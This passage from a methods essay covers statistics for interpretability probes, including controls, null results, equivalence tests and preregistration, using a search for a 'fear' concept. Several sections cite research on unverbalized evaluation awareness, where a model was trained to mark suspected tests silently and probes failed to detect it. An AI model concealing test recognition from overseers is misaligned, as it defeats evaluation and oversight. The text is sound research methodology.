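| Smaller model | 1 | 1 | 0.065 + 0.935 = 1.000 |
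| Larger model | 2 | 1 | 0.130 + 0.935 = 1.065 |

The word could move to the top of the list while the score on the concept vector rises by only 6.5%. That figure comes from Claude, so it may differ in open models.

A concept that became more concentrated in a few tokens would also produce more hits without a higher average, because a single spike can count as a hit. Gurnee and colleagues read 25 evenly spaced layers in each model, so differences in hit rate between models don't come from the number of layers searched. But the Jacobian lens may work better on larger models.

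The wording of the prompts is a less likely explanation for this disagreement. The replicators also tried the "focus" and "ignore" wordings from the Claude study, and these gave no more control over the concept-vector scores than Lindsey's wording did. In general, though, wording can determine the result. Noël wrote six prompts that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. He built a probe from each pair and computed the correlation, across four Qwen2.5 models, between model size and how well the probe detected tests. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Two published studies had reported opposite trends with size, and both of their correlations fell within this range.

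Noël probed for the recognition of tests, and nobody has repeated the work with fear. The result still suggests being suspicious of any trend, or absence of one, that is based on a single pair of instructions, including the lack of a trend in the open models. The Claude figures at least average over several phrasings. To settle the matter, researchers would have to apply both measures to the same models, with several phrasings and a "mention only" condition. They could do this without access to Claude, because Jacobian lenses for some open models are already available online. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how the J-space changes with model size.

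### Comparing each sentence with itself

A weak effect is easier to detect if the researcher compares the same sentence under two instructions, as in the Gemma 3 27B experiment, because differences between sentences then largely cancel out. If the scores under both instructions have a standard deviation σ across sentences and a correlation r, the differences between them have a standard deviation of

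σ √(2(1 − r))

For example, suppose the score rises by 0.015, with σ = 0.03, r = 0.95 and 50 sentences for each instruction. An analysis that ignored the pairing would have a standard error of 0.006, putting the rise 2.5 standard errors from zero. Pairing reduces the standard error to 0.0013, which puts the rise more than 11 standard errors from zero.

Running the same prompt through the same model again adds no information, because the activations will be identical apart from tiny rounding differences. New information comes only from changing the sentences, the phrasing, the concepts or the model.

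### Fifty sentences about fear are one concept

The sample a study needs depends on its claim. A study that tests fear with 50 sentences can provide evidence about fear in that model, but it can't show that the model represents whatever emotion it is told to think about, because it tested only one emotion.

Suppose the effect varies between concepts with a standard deviation of 0.02, and between sentences for the same concept with a standard deviation of 0.01. For C concepts with S sentences each, the standard error for concepts in general is

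√(0.02²/C + 0.01²/(C × S))

The same 50 trials can then be worth very different amounts:

| Design | Standard error for concepts in general |
|---|---|
| 1 concept, 50 sentences | 0.020 |
| 10 concepts, 5 sentences each | 0.0065 |
| 50 concepts, 1 sentence each | 0.0032 |

Treating the 50 sentences about fear as independent samples of concepts would give a standard error of 0.0014, which is 14 times too small. Noël connects this error to a 1973 paper by the psychologist Herbert Clark, who called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Psychologists had tested many people on a few words and drawn conclusions about language as a whole. The 14-model study avoids the error by averaging over each word's sentences, then basing its error bars on the 50 words.

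Even a claim limited to fear needs more than one pair of prompts. When Noël built two directions from the same pair of prompts but different tasks, their cosine was 0.9995. With different pairs of prompts, it averaged 0.37 (about 68 degrees). One task was enough to recover a pair's direction almost perfectly, so hundreds more would only have made the estimate for that wording more precise. However, his tasks were identical across conditions. In another researcher's prompts, whose items varied more, a single item recovered the direction poorly.

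Noël also estimated how well such a study can rank models. The estimate is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the models themselves:

reliability = M / (M + P/k + I/n + R/(kn))

Here M is the variance between models, P is how much the models' ranking varies with the prompt, I is how much it varies with the test items, and R is the remaining noise. The number of prompts is k, and the number of sets of items is n. With one prompt and one set, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021 and unlimited prompts to 0.541, both below the usual target of 0.80.

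By this calculation, about nine pairs of prompts would reach the target if models differed as much as the published scores imply. These numbers come from only four models of one family and would not apply to fear, though the formula still does. A pilot with a few phrasings of "think about fear" would show whether the phrasing or the sentences add more noise.

### Trials in which the text changed

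Excluding the trials in which the model altered the sentence, as in the Gemma 3 27B experiment, can bias the result because the representations may be strongest in those trials.

Suppose that in 70 of 100 trials the instruction raises the fear score by 0.01, and the model copies correctly. In the other 30, it raises the score by 0.04, and the model writes something about fear. The average rise is 0.019, but it falls to 0.010 if the researcher discards those 30 trials. This bias can also create a false trend across models. If a small model writes about fear more often than a large one, the researcher discards more of the small model's strong trials, and the large model appears to represent fear more strongly.

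Leaving out a trial in one condition also means leaving out its partner in the other. Otherwise, the "think" average covers only the sentences where fear didn't fit easily, while the comparison average covers every sentence.

Prefilling, as in the 14-model study, avoids the exclusions, but the model may be processing a sentence it would not have written. To check this, the replicators calculated the probability that each model would have produced the whole sentence. For the Qwen and Gemma models, this probability was high under both instructions when the last token was excluded. Under "think", a comma was often more likely than the final full stop, which would have continued the sentence. The probability was lower for the Tulu models, mainly because they tended to begin with a quotation mark.

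If a researcher lets the model write, the altered trials are still partly usable. The text is the same as in the other conditions until the first changed word, so the activations up to that point are comparable. Reporting the result with and without these partial trials would show how much excluding them changes it.

### Random labels

These statistics can show that a difference is real, but the measuring method may have produced it rather than the concept. Probes in particular can learn a task by themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with parts of speech such as noun and verb. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict these tags from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Since the tags mean nothing, a probe can succeed only by memorising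 which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score similarly on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising words. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4. The first layer may have been more accurate only because it made individual words easier to identify.

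The researcher could give each story topic a random label, train a probe on those labels, and test it on new stories about the same topics. A probe that predicts the labels well is recognising topics, such as car parks and meadows, and might do the same when trained to detect fear. Stories about the same topic must share a label. If every story had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new stories, so every probe would seem to pass the test, whatever it had learned.

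Other researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English, while a control task always gives it the same tag, which makes the control easier and less like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave the wrong answer. Its method predicted random tags with 74.5% accuracy, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method compared, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect that a fear probe has memorised its answers, but it doesn't prove it.

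A concept vector isn't trained, so it has much less room to memorise. It can still mislead, and Noël adapted the control to test it. For a vector built from pairs of frightening and calm scenes, the researcher would flip a coin for each pair to decide which scene counts as frightening:

shuffled vector = average of s × (frightening − calm), where s is randomly +1 or −1

Shuffling mostly cancels out real differences between the scenes, and the shuffled vector goes through the same analysis as the real one, including the search for the best layer. Noël did this 200 times with a published set of prompts for detecting tests. The shuffled vectors' average scores were 70–116% of the published scores, depending on the model and the prompt format. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the shuffled vectors averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other.

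Taking the best of many layers explains part of this, but the examples used for scoring probably explain more. One group was multiple-choice questions and the other was ordinary requests, and a classifier that only counted words could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. When two groups differ in so many ways, even a random direction will separate them to some extent. A fear vector that separates horror stories from encyclopedia articles may likewise be detecting differences other than fear.

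The control doesn't overturn every result. In one of the studies Noël reanalysed, scores increased with model size, with a correlation of 0.60. After he subtracted what the search for the best layer contributes by chance, the correlation was still 0.56.

### Untrained networks

Another control keeps the same labels but replaces the trained model with one that has random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to predict from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive, then did the same with 100 randomly initialized copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. The later layers did show an upward trend.

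A network with random weights can do this because each word still gets its own vector. Averaging the activations over a review preserves a rough record of which words it contains, so a probe can learn that "awful" suggests a negative review even though the network has learned nothing about the word's meaning.

The paper found a similar pattern for parts of speech, where only the middle layers did better than the random copies. As it points out, the other layers may still contain the information. The comparison with random copies measures only what the trained layers add, and much of the information is already available from the words and survives a pass through random layers.

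To find out what a model's layers add beyond the meaning of individual words, researchers can keep the trained word vectors and randomise only the layers. The paper did this with Pythia-160m, a small open model, using probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far larger than chance would produce.

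In the copying task, even an untrained network might pass a test that compares "think about fear" with a prompt that lacks the word "fear". Its attention is spread almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so a little of every word in the prompt, including "fear", should reach every later token and raise the fear score. The score should be about equally high under "mention only", which is another reason to compare against that prompt.

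*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. A latent that someone can plausibly label "fear" is therefore weak evidence that the model represents fear, unless the latent does something that latents from a random network don't.

The paper argues that better statistics will solve only part of the problem. Correcting for multiple comparisons would have been enough to fix the salmon result, but in a neural network several incompatible explanations often fit the same data equally well. A higher score on the bear scene could reflect fear, threat or general alarm, and running ten thousand more trials with the same scene would make the score more precise without showing which. Separating the explanations requires scenes for which they predict different scores.

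### What small models add

A small model may not follow the instruction. The open-model study shows that even models with fewer than a billion parameters can respond to "think about", but prefilling can hide a failure to do the task. It helps to try a visible version first, in which the model copies the sentence and then writes the name of the emotion. If it can't follow both instructions when both results are visible, an empty readout in the hidden version is weak evidence that it can't represent fear.

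A small model's concept of fear may also be cruder, as Keeman's results for the smallest model suggest. If the model represents little more than general badness, its fear and sadness vectors will be almost the same. A researcher can check this by building two fear vectors from different sets of prompts. If they resemble each other no more than either resembles the sadness vector, the model may not represent fear separately, or the vectors may be too noisy to tell. The two sets need different wording, because with the same wording even a poor vector can look almost perfectly consistent, as Noël's 0.9995 shows.

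Outlier dimensions, the oversized numbers that caused trouble in Gemma 3, also occur in larger models and can easily hide a weak effect. If an activation has 1,024 numbers, one of which is always about 100 while the others are around 1, its length is about 105. Without the large number, it would be 32. If fear is represented only in the other numbers, the outlier reduces its cosine to less than a third of what it would otherwise be. And if the fear vector has a value of 0.05 in the outlier dimension, that alone adds 100 × 0.05 / 105, or 0.048, to the fear score of every text, which is more than the spread expected from random directions.

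Subtracting the average activation removes both problems if the average comes from prompts without the concept, as it did in the 14-model study. Subtracting an average over the "think about fear" trials would remove part of the effect, because that average would contain fear. The first token of the input is best left out, because in Gemma 3 27B its vector is about 20 times as long as those of other tokens.

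Finally, small models tolerate less interference, as the incoherent output in the GPT-2 experiment showed. The researcher can find a safe range by adding random vectors of increasing length and noting the length at which the model stops copying the sentence correctly. Below that length, if the fear vector has an effect that random vectors of the same length don't, that is evidence about the direction. Above it, any vector may make the model stop writing about paintings.

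## Reporting a probe that found nothing

Suppose the fear score is slightly higher under "think about fear" than under "mention only", but the difference is not statistically significant. It would be a mistake to write that the instruction had no effect. "Not significant" means that if the instruction had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large more than 5% of the time, by the usual convention. This can happen because there is no effect or because the study was too small to detect one. The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland warned medical researchers about this in their 1995 note *Absence of Evidence Is Not Evidence of Absence*.

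Tests of Claude show that an absence can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on whether Claude recognises that it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified the test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Someone who counted only the spontaneous remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

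A null result is informative only if readers can work out what it excludes. They need to see a positive control, the smallest effect that would matter, an interval around the estimate and a full list of what the researcher tried.

### Twenty trials without a hit

In an invented experiment, a researcher runs "think about fear" on 20 sentences, and no fear word reaches the top ten of the readout in any of them. If the true hit rate is p, the probability of 20 misses is (1 − p)²⁰. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is the rate at which that probability falls to 2.5%:

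p = 1 − 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.17

This calculation uses a method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The true rate could therefore be anything from zero to about 17% of sentences. Lowering the upper limit to 5% would take 72 trials without a hit, and 1% would take 368. The 400 failures on Llama 3.1 405B put the limit just below 1%, but only for the settings in that study.

The limit applies to the hit rate, and fear may be present more often than the readout detects it. If the readout detects fear in only 60% of the trials where it is present, a hit rate of 17% would correspond to fear in about 28% of trials. The researcher needs to know the readout's sensitivity to make this conversion.

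### A positive control close to the real search

A positive control measures this sensitivity on cases where fear is known to be present. It's easy to choose cases that are too obvious. A readout that detects fear in "She screamed in terror" might still miss a faint trace of it at "ook".

A closer control would add a weak fear vector to the activations over the copied sentence and reduce its strength step by step. The detection limit is the lowest strength at which the readout still detects the vector in, for example, 80% of trials. The injected vector should come from different texts than the scoring vector, because adding a vector to an activation almost always raises its score on that same vector. Even then, the control only shows that the readout can detect this form of fear, and the model might produce another form on its own.

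Donnelly and colleagues built a different kind of control, in which the model's behaviour indicates what it has detected. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it classified the conversation as a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol then labelled each conversation. The symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and in 94.3% when the system prompt announced an evaluation.

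Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten linear probes, 22 scores based on the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles. They report that none of these recovered the label reliably. If such a method finds no sign that a model suspects it is being tested, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect it.

The label is also imperfect. In a set of scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, the symbol appeared in only 0.4% of answers, even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. The model may have read that it was being tested and still not written the symbol. Some of the instruments' apparent errors could therefore be errors in the label.

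### Showing that an effect is small

A second invented experiment compares the fear scores for the same sentences under "think about fear" and "mention only". The average difference is 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across sentences. Before the experiment, the researcher decided that a difference below 0.005 would be too small to matter. This is the smallest effect of interest. The same average has very different implications with 10 and with 50 sentences:

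| | 10 pairs | 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| p-value for "no difference" | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 90% interval | −0.004 to 0.008 | −0.0004 to 0.0044 |
| Conclusion | Nothing is settled | Any effect is smaller than 0.005 |

Neither difference is significant. The small study has the higher p-value, but this is not stronger evidence for no effect, because the study's interval includes effects well above 0.005. A study with ten pairs would miss a true effect of 0.005 about 70% of the time.

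The conclusion in the last column comes from an equivalence test. Donald Schuirmann described the standard version in 1987 for deciding whether two drug formulations are similar enough to be interchangeable. It consists of two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the effect is 0.005 or more and the other of the hypothesis that it is −0.005 or less. If we can reject both at the 5% level, we conclude that the effect is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.005 and 0.005, which is why the table uses 90% intervals instead of the more familiar 95%. With 50 pairs, the two p-values are about 0.02 and far below 0.001, so we can reject both hypotheses. With 10 pairs, the first p-value is about 0.18, so the test fails.

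An effect can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. With 500 pairs and the same average, the interval would run from about 0.0013 to 0.0027. The instruction would then have a real effect, but it would be smaller than the researcher's threshold.

A researcher can claim that the effect is small at *every* layer only if the test succeeds at each one. Testing more layers therefore doesn't make it easier to reach this claim by luck, whereas it would if one significant layer were enough to claim a discovery. The researcher doesn't need a Bonferroni correction, but does need enough data for the test to succeed at the noisiest layer.

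A cosine has no natural unit, so the threshold of 0.005 needs a justification. One way to set it is to inject fear at decreasing strengths and find the smallest rise in the score that still changes the model's behaviour, such as its choice between a safe and a risky activity. Another is to take a fraction of the rise that "think about aquariums" produces in the aquarium score. People will disagree about the threshold, so the report should give the interval as well as the conclusion. A reader who thinks a rise of 0.003 would matter can then see that the test on 50 pairs did not exclude it.

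### How much one miss should change a belief

Equivalence tests set limits on the size of an effect. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if fear is absent / probability of the data if fear is present

The new odds that fear is absent are the prior odds multiplied by this factor. Harold Jeffreys developed the method in the 1930s.

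Suppose that an invented probe detects fear in 60% of cases where it is known to be present and gives false alarms in 5% of cases where it is absent. It therefore misses fear 40% of the time and correctly finds nothing 95% of the time. After one trial in which it finds nothing, the Bayes factor is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. A researcher who thought fear was 50% likely to be present should now think it

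0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 30%

likely. Someone who started at 90% should still be at 79%. Jeffreys considered factors below about 3 barely worth mentioning, and this one falls below that line.

Two misses would lower the belief from 50% to 15%, but only if they are independent. A second miss at the next layer of the same sentence doesn't count, because whatever hid fear at one layer probably hid it at the next. The 60% detection rate also has to apply to the kind of fear in question. If the probe detected 60% of cases in frightening stories but would detect only 15% in the copying task, one miss would lower the belief from 50% to 47%.

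With continuous scores, the researcher also has to specify how large an effect to expect if the instruction works. This choice can determine the result. For the example with 50 pairs, treating the average as normally distributed gives:

| Expected effect if the instruction works | Bayes factor in favour of no effect |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.002 | 0.4 |
| Exactly 0.005 | 3.5 |
| Around zero, with a spread of 0.01 | 2.7 |
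| Around zero, with a spread of 0.1 | 26 |

The factor in the last row is so high mainly because the alternative spreads its predictions over large effects that nobody had good reason to expect, so it is weaker evidence that the instruction had no effect than it seems. A report should therefore state the alternative and show how the factor changes under other reasonable ones. A Bayes factor can also show that the data are too weak to decide. With only 10 pairs, for example, the factor against an effect of exactly 0.005 would be 1.3.

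### Choosing the layers before seeing the scores

A search for fear involves choosing a layer, token, vector, phrasing, word list and exclusion rule, and this freedom can produce false positives. The psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated the problem in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). Combining four common kinds of flexibility in collecting and analysing data raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%.

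The same freedom can produce a null result. Suppose the instruction works, and each of ten independent analyses has an 80% chance of detecting its effect. The probability that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A researcher who expects to find nothing could stop at an analysis that missed the effect and report the null result in good faith.

Preregistration limits this freedom. Before collecting the data, the researcher publishes a dated plan that fixes the prompts, layers, tokens, vectors, exclusions, smallest effect of interest and rule for drawing a conclusion. The plan should also fix the sample size. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.010 and a threshold of 0.005, about 36 pairs would give an 80% chance of a clear equivalence result if the instruction truly had no effect.

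A researcher who preregisters a plan can still explore. They can run a pilot on other sentences to see which layers are readable, and can add unplanned analyses later if the report labels them as unplanned. Preregistering a readout doesn't guarantee that it could detect fear.

Some published work gets part of the benefit by choosing settings without using the labels under test. Donnelly and colleagues took their Jacobian lens scores from layers 24 to 58, which earlier work had identified as the useful range. They chose the layer for each linear probe using separate data from the original model. This kept them from picking a layer because it happened to agree or disagree with the § symbol.

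Even without a plan, the researcher should list their attempts, including the vectors that did not work, the phrasings they abandoned and the models that failed the control. Otherwise a reader can't tell a thorough search from a single attempt.

### A J-space reproduction on small models

*JLence* is one person's reproduction of the J-space research, run on a Mac and published on GitHub without peer review. The author rebuilt the method from a blog post's description and tested Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Five of six main findings reproduced at least partly. For example, given a prompt about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first in Gemma 2 9B six layers before the logit lens did. This is a useful positive control because it shows that the lens can read unspoken words in that model.

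The sixth finding was selectivity, the claim that removing J-space content damages reasoning much more than automatic tasks. The author removed 40 directions from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and compared the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size:

| Drop in performance | J-space directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Automatic tasks | 17.4% | 42.9% |

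*JLence* calls the two drops in reasoning indistinguishable and concludes that the J-space isn't selective in models of this size. Its summary gives neither the number of questions nor an interval, so readers can't tell how large a difference the test could have missed. If each figure came from 100 questions and each drop were the share of questions lost, the difference of 3.8 points would have a 95% interval from about −9 to 17.

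Selectivity also depends on both rows of the table. Removing the J-space directions hurt reasoning 18.2 points more than automatic tasks, while removing the random ones hurt reasoning 11.1 points less than automatic tasks. These results differ by 29.3 points, in the direction expected if the effect is selective. *JLence* doesn't test this difference. If each figure came from 100 questions, the same invented number as before, the interval for the difference would run from about 11 to 47, which would be evidence for selectivity. With 30 questions per figure, it would include zero.

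The control result is also surprising. Removing 40 random directions reduced performance on automatic tasks by 43%, but Gemma's activations have 3,584 numbers, so those directions should contain only about 1% of an activation's squared length. The random set may have been unusual, or the measurements noisy. Repeating the test with many random sets would help to distinguish these explanations.

*JLence*'s method also differed from the original in ways that could explain its result. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* removed the ten J-lens directions most active at each token, so the set changed with the content. It first confirmed that the strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions from near perfect to near zero. Across fourteen tasks, the removal hardly affected multiple-choice questions, but it brought performance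 on translation and sonnet writing well below that of a smaller Claude model. *JLence* used the same 40 directions for every token. These captured what the J-lens vectors have most in common, which may not include the concept the model needs at a given moment.

Taken at face value, the null result counts only against the claim that removing this fixed set of directions from this model nearly abolishes reasoning. It doesn't exclude a moderate selective effect, or a strong one from removing whichever directions are active at each token. *JLence* also tried a version that followed the active directions in the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter Qwen models. Reasoning didn't collapse either, and removing random directions did at least as much damage. This version is closer to the original method, so its result makes the null more credible for those models.

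*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found a clearer effect in a Qwen model after removing the ten word directions that best reconstructed the activation at each chosen layer and token. The model still got 64% of its answers right, compared with 97% when ten random word directions were removed instead. This shows that the active directions matter for the answers, but not that automatic tasks are spared. The study also tested models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Removing one direction in the second pass did not change these models' behaviour, because the next pass could reconstruct it, but removing ten did. A null result from a narrow intervention may therefore only show that the model can reconstruct what was removed.

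*JLence* attributes the missing selectivity to model size, but it changed the method as well as the model, so its results can't show which change was responsible. Neel Nanda was more careful in interpreting his team's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, which appears in the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues. The team did not reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic, and he wrote that experimenter error or a weaker model could plausibly explain this.

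### Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders

A negative result from Google DeepMind shows the value of a good comparison. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoder latents could help detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on some jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) and tested them on others. They expected a probe built on a few interpretable latents to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better than an ordinary linear probe, which can use any pattern in the activations.

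Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, with an AUROC of 0.999. A single latent could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

In this experiment, the linear probe is a positive control. Its success shows that the activations contained information about harmful intent, so the latents' failure can't be explained by Gemma not representing it. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. On the unfamiliar set, this probe scored 0.048 lower than the one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded something relevant.

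Smith and colleagues also tried to improve the method before reporting that it had failed. They suspected that their autoencoders had been trained on too little chat data, so they trained new versions in several ways, but this closed only about half of the gap. They also disclose a bias that probably favored the linear probe. They had learned from the latents that only the harmless examples contained questions, and they removed this accidental clue from the data. The linear probe might otherwise have relied on it.

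The team suggests that the result may have arisen because harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, or because the autoencoder learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. The team writes that no single negative result should change anyone's mind much. But this one, together with similar findings elsewhere, led them to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they did not conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless.

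One of those findings came from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared such probes with simpler methods over many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They conclude that current sparse autoencoders have shortcomings but can't rule out that the autoencoders are useful for other tasks. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare against. They also note in the first paper that other researchers had published few negative results, which makes the successes harder to interpret.

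Later in 2025, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues replied with *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They accept the negative results but argue that these cover only one kind of use, acting on known concepts. Nanda, who co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, took a similarly mixed view in his 2026 commentary. He called sparse autoencoders useful but limited and flawed, and expected them to capture more of the important concepts than the Jacobian lens does, but with more noise.

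A search for fear that relies only on sparse latents uses them for the task where they have done worst, which is finding a concept chosen in advance. If no latent responds to fear but a linear probe detects it in new texts, the report should say that the autoencoder has no clear fear latent, not that the model lacks the concept.

### What a null allows a researcher to write

Each statement below claims more than the one before it and needs additional evidence.

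| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "This readout did not detect fear at these layers." | The result, with the model, prompts, tokens, layers and threshold |
| "Any fear that this readout can detect was weaker than a stated level." | A positive control at that level in the same task, and an interval that excludes anything stronger |
| "The instruction had no effect on fear large enough to matter, on any measure we used." | The same for several kinds of readout, at all copied tokens and useful layers, compared with "mention only" |
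| "The model did not use fear in this task." | Removing fear in its various forms leaves behaviour unchanged, while the same removal changes behaviour in a task that needs fear |
| "The model did not represent fear during this task." | All of the above, and good reason to think that no unreadable form of fear was present |
| "The model does not represent fear." | Failure to find fear in any task, including those that require it |

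Most single experiments support only the first statement, though a well-designed one can support the second. The third needs several methods, because word lists and concept vectors miss different things. Even establishing the third statement doesn't show which of the possible causes kept fear from appearing.

The fourth statement is about whether the model uses the fear representation, so testing it requires an intervention. A researcher could remove the representation while the model copies the sentence, and again while it decides whether the woman should back away from the bear. If only the decision changes, the model probably didn't need the representation to copy the sentence. Without the second task, an unchanged copy would be weak evidence, because the removal might not have worked.

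No current method can fully establish the fifth statement, because the model could always represent fear in a form the method can't read. The sixth is almost certainly false of any capable language model. A model that can explain why someone would run from a bear has some representation of fear, even if the readout is empty during a copying task.

### A model report

The following paragraph uses the example with 50 pairs. All its details are invented.

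> We tested whether an open model with 9 billion parameters represents fear more strongly when we tell it to think about fear while copying a neutral sentence. We compared this instruction with a prompt that only mentions fear, using 50 sentences and a fear vector built from separate stories. We preregistered the prompts, the vector, the measure (cosine similarity averaged over layers 16 to 34 and all copied tokens), and a smallest effect of interest of 0.005. In a pilot, injected fear below that level did not change the model's choices between safe and risky activities. The average difference was 0.002, and its 90% interval (−0.0004 to 0.0044) excludes an effect of 0.005 or more. As a positive control, we injected a weak fear vector, built from different texts, into the copied sentences. This raised the average score by 0.006 (90% interval 0.004 to 0.008). We also tried two other phrasings.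 One gave a similar result, and the other was inconclusive (interval −0.002 to 0.007). We excluded no trials. We conclude that the registered instruction did not raise fear by an amount that matters on this measure at these layers. We did not test other kinds of readout, and the model may have represented fear in a form that this vector does not capture. When we asked in a separate conversation what a woman facing a bear would feel, the model answered "fear", so these results do not suggest that it lacks the concept.
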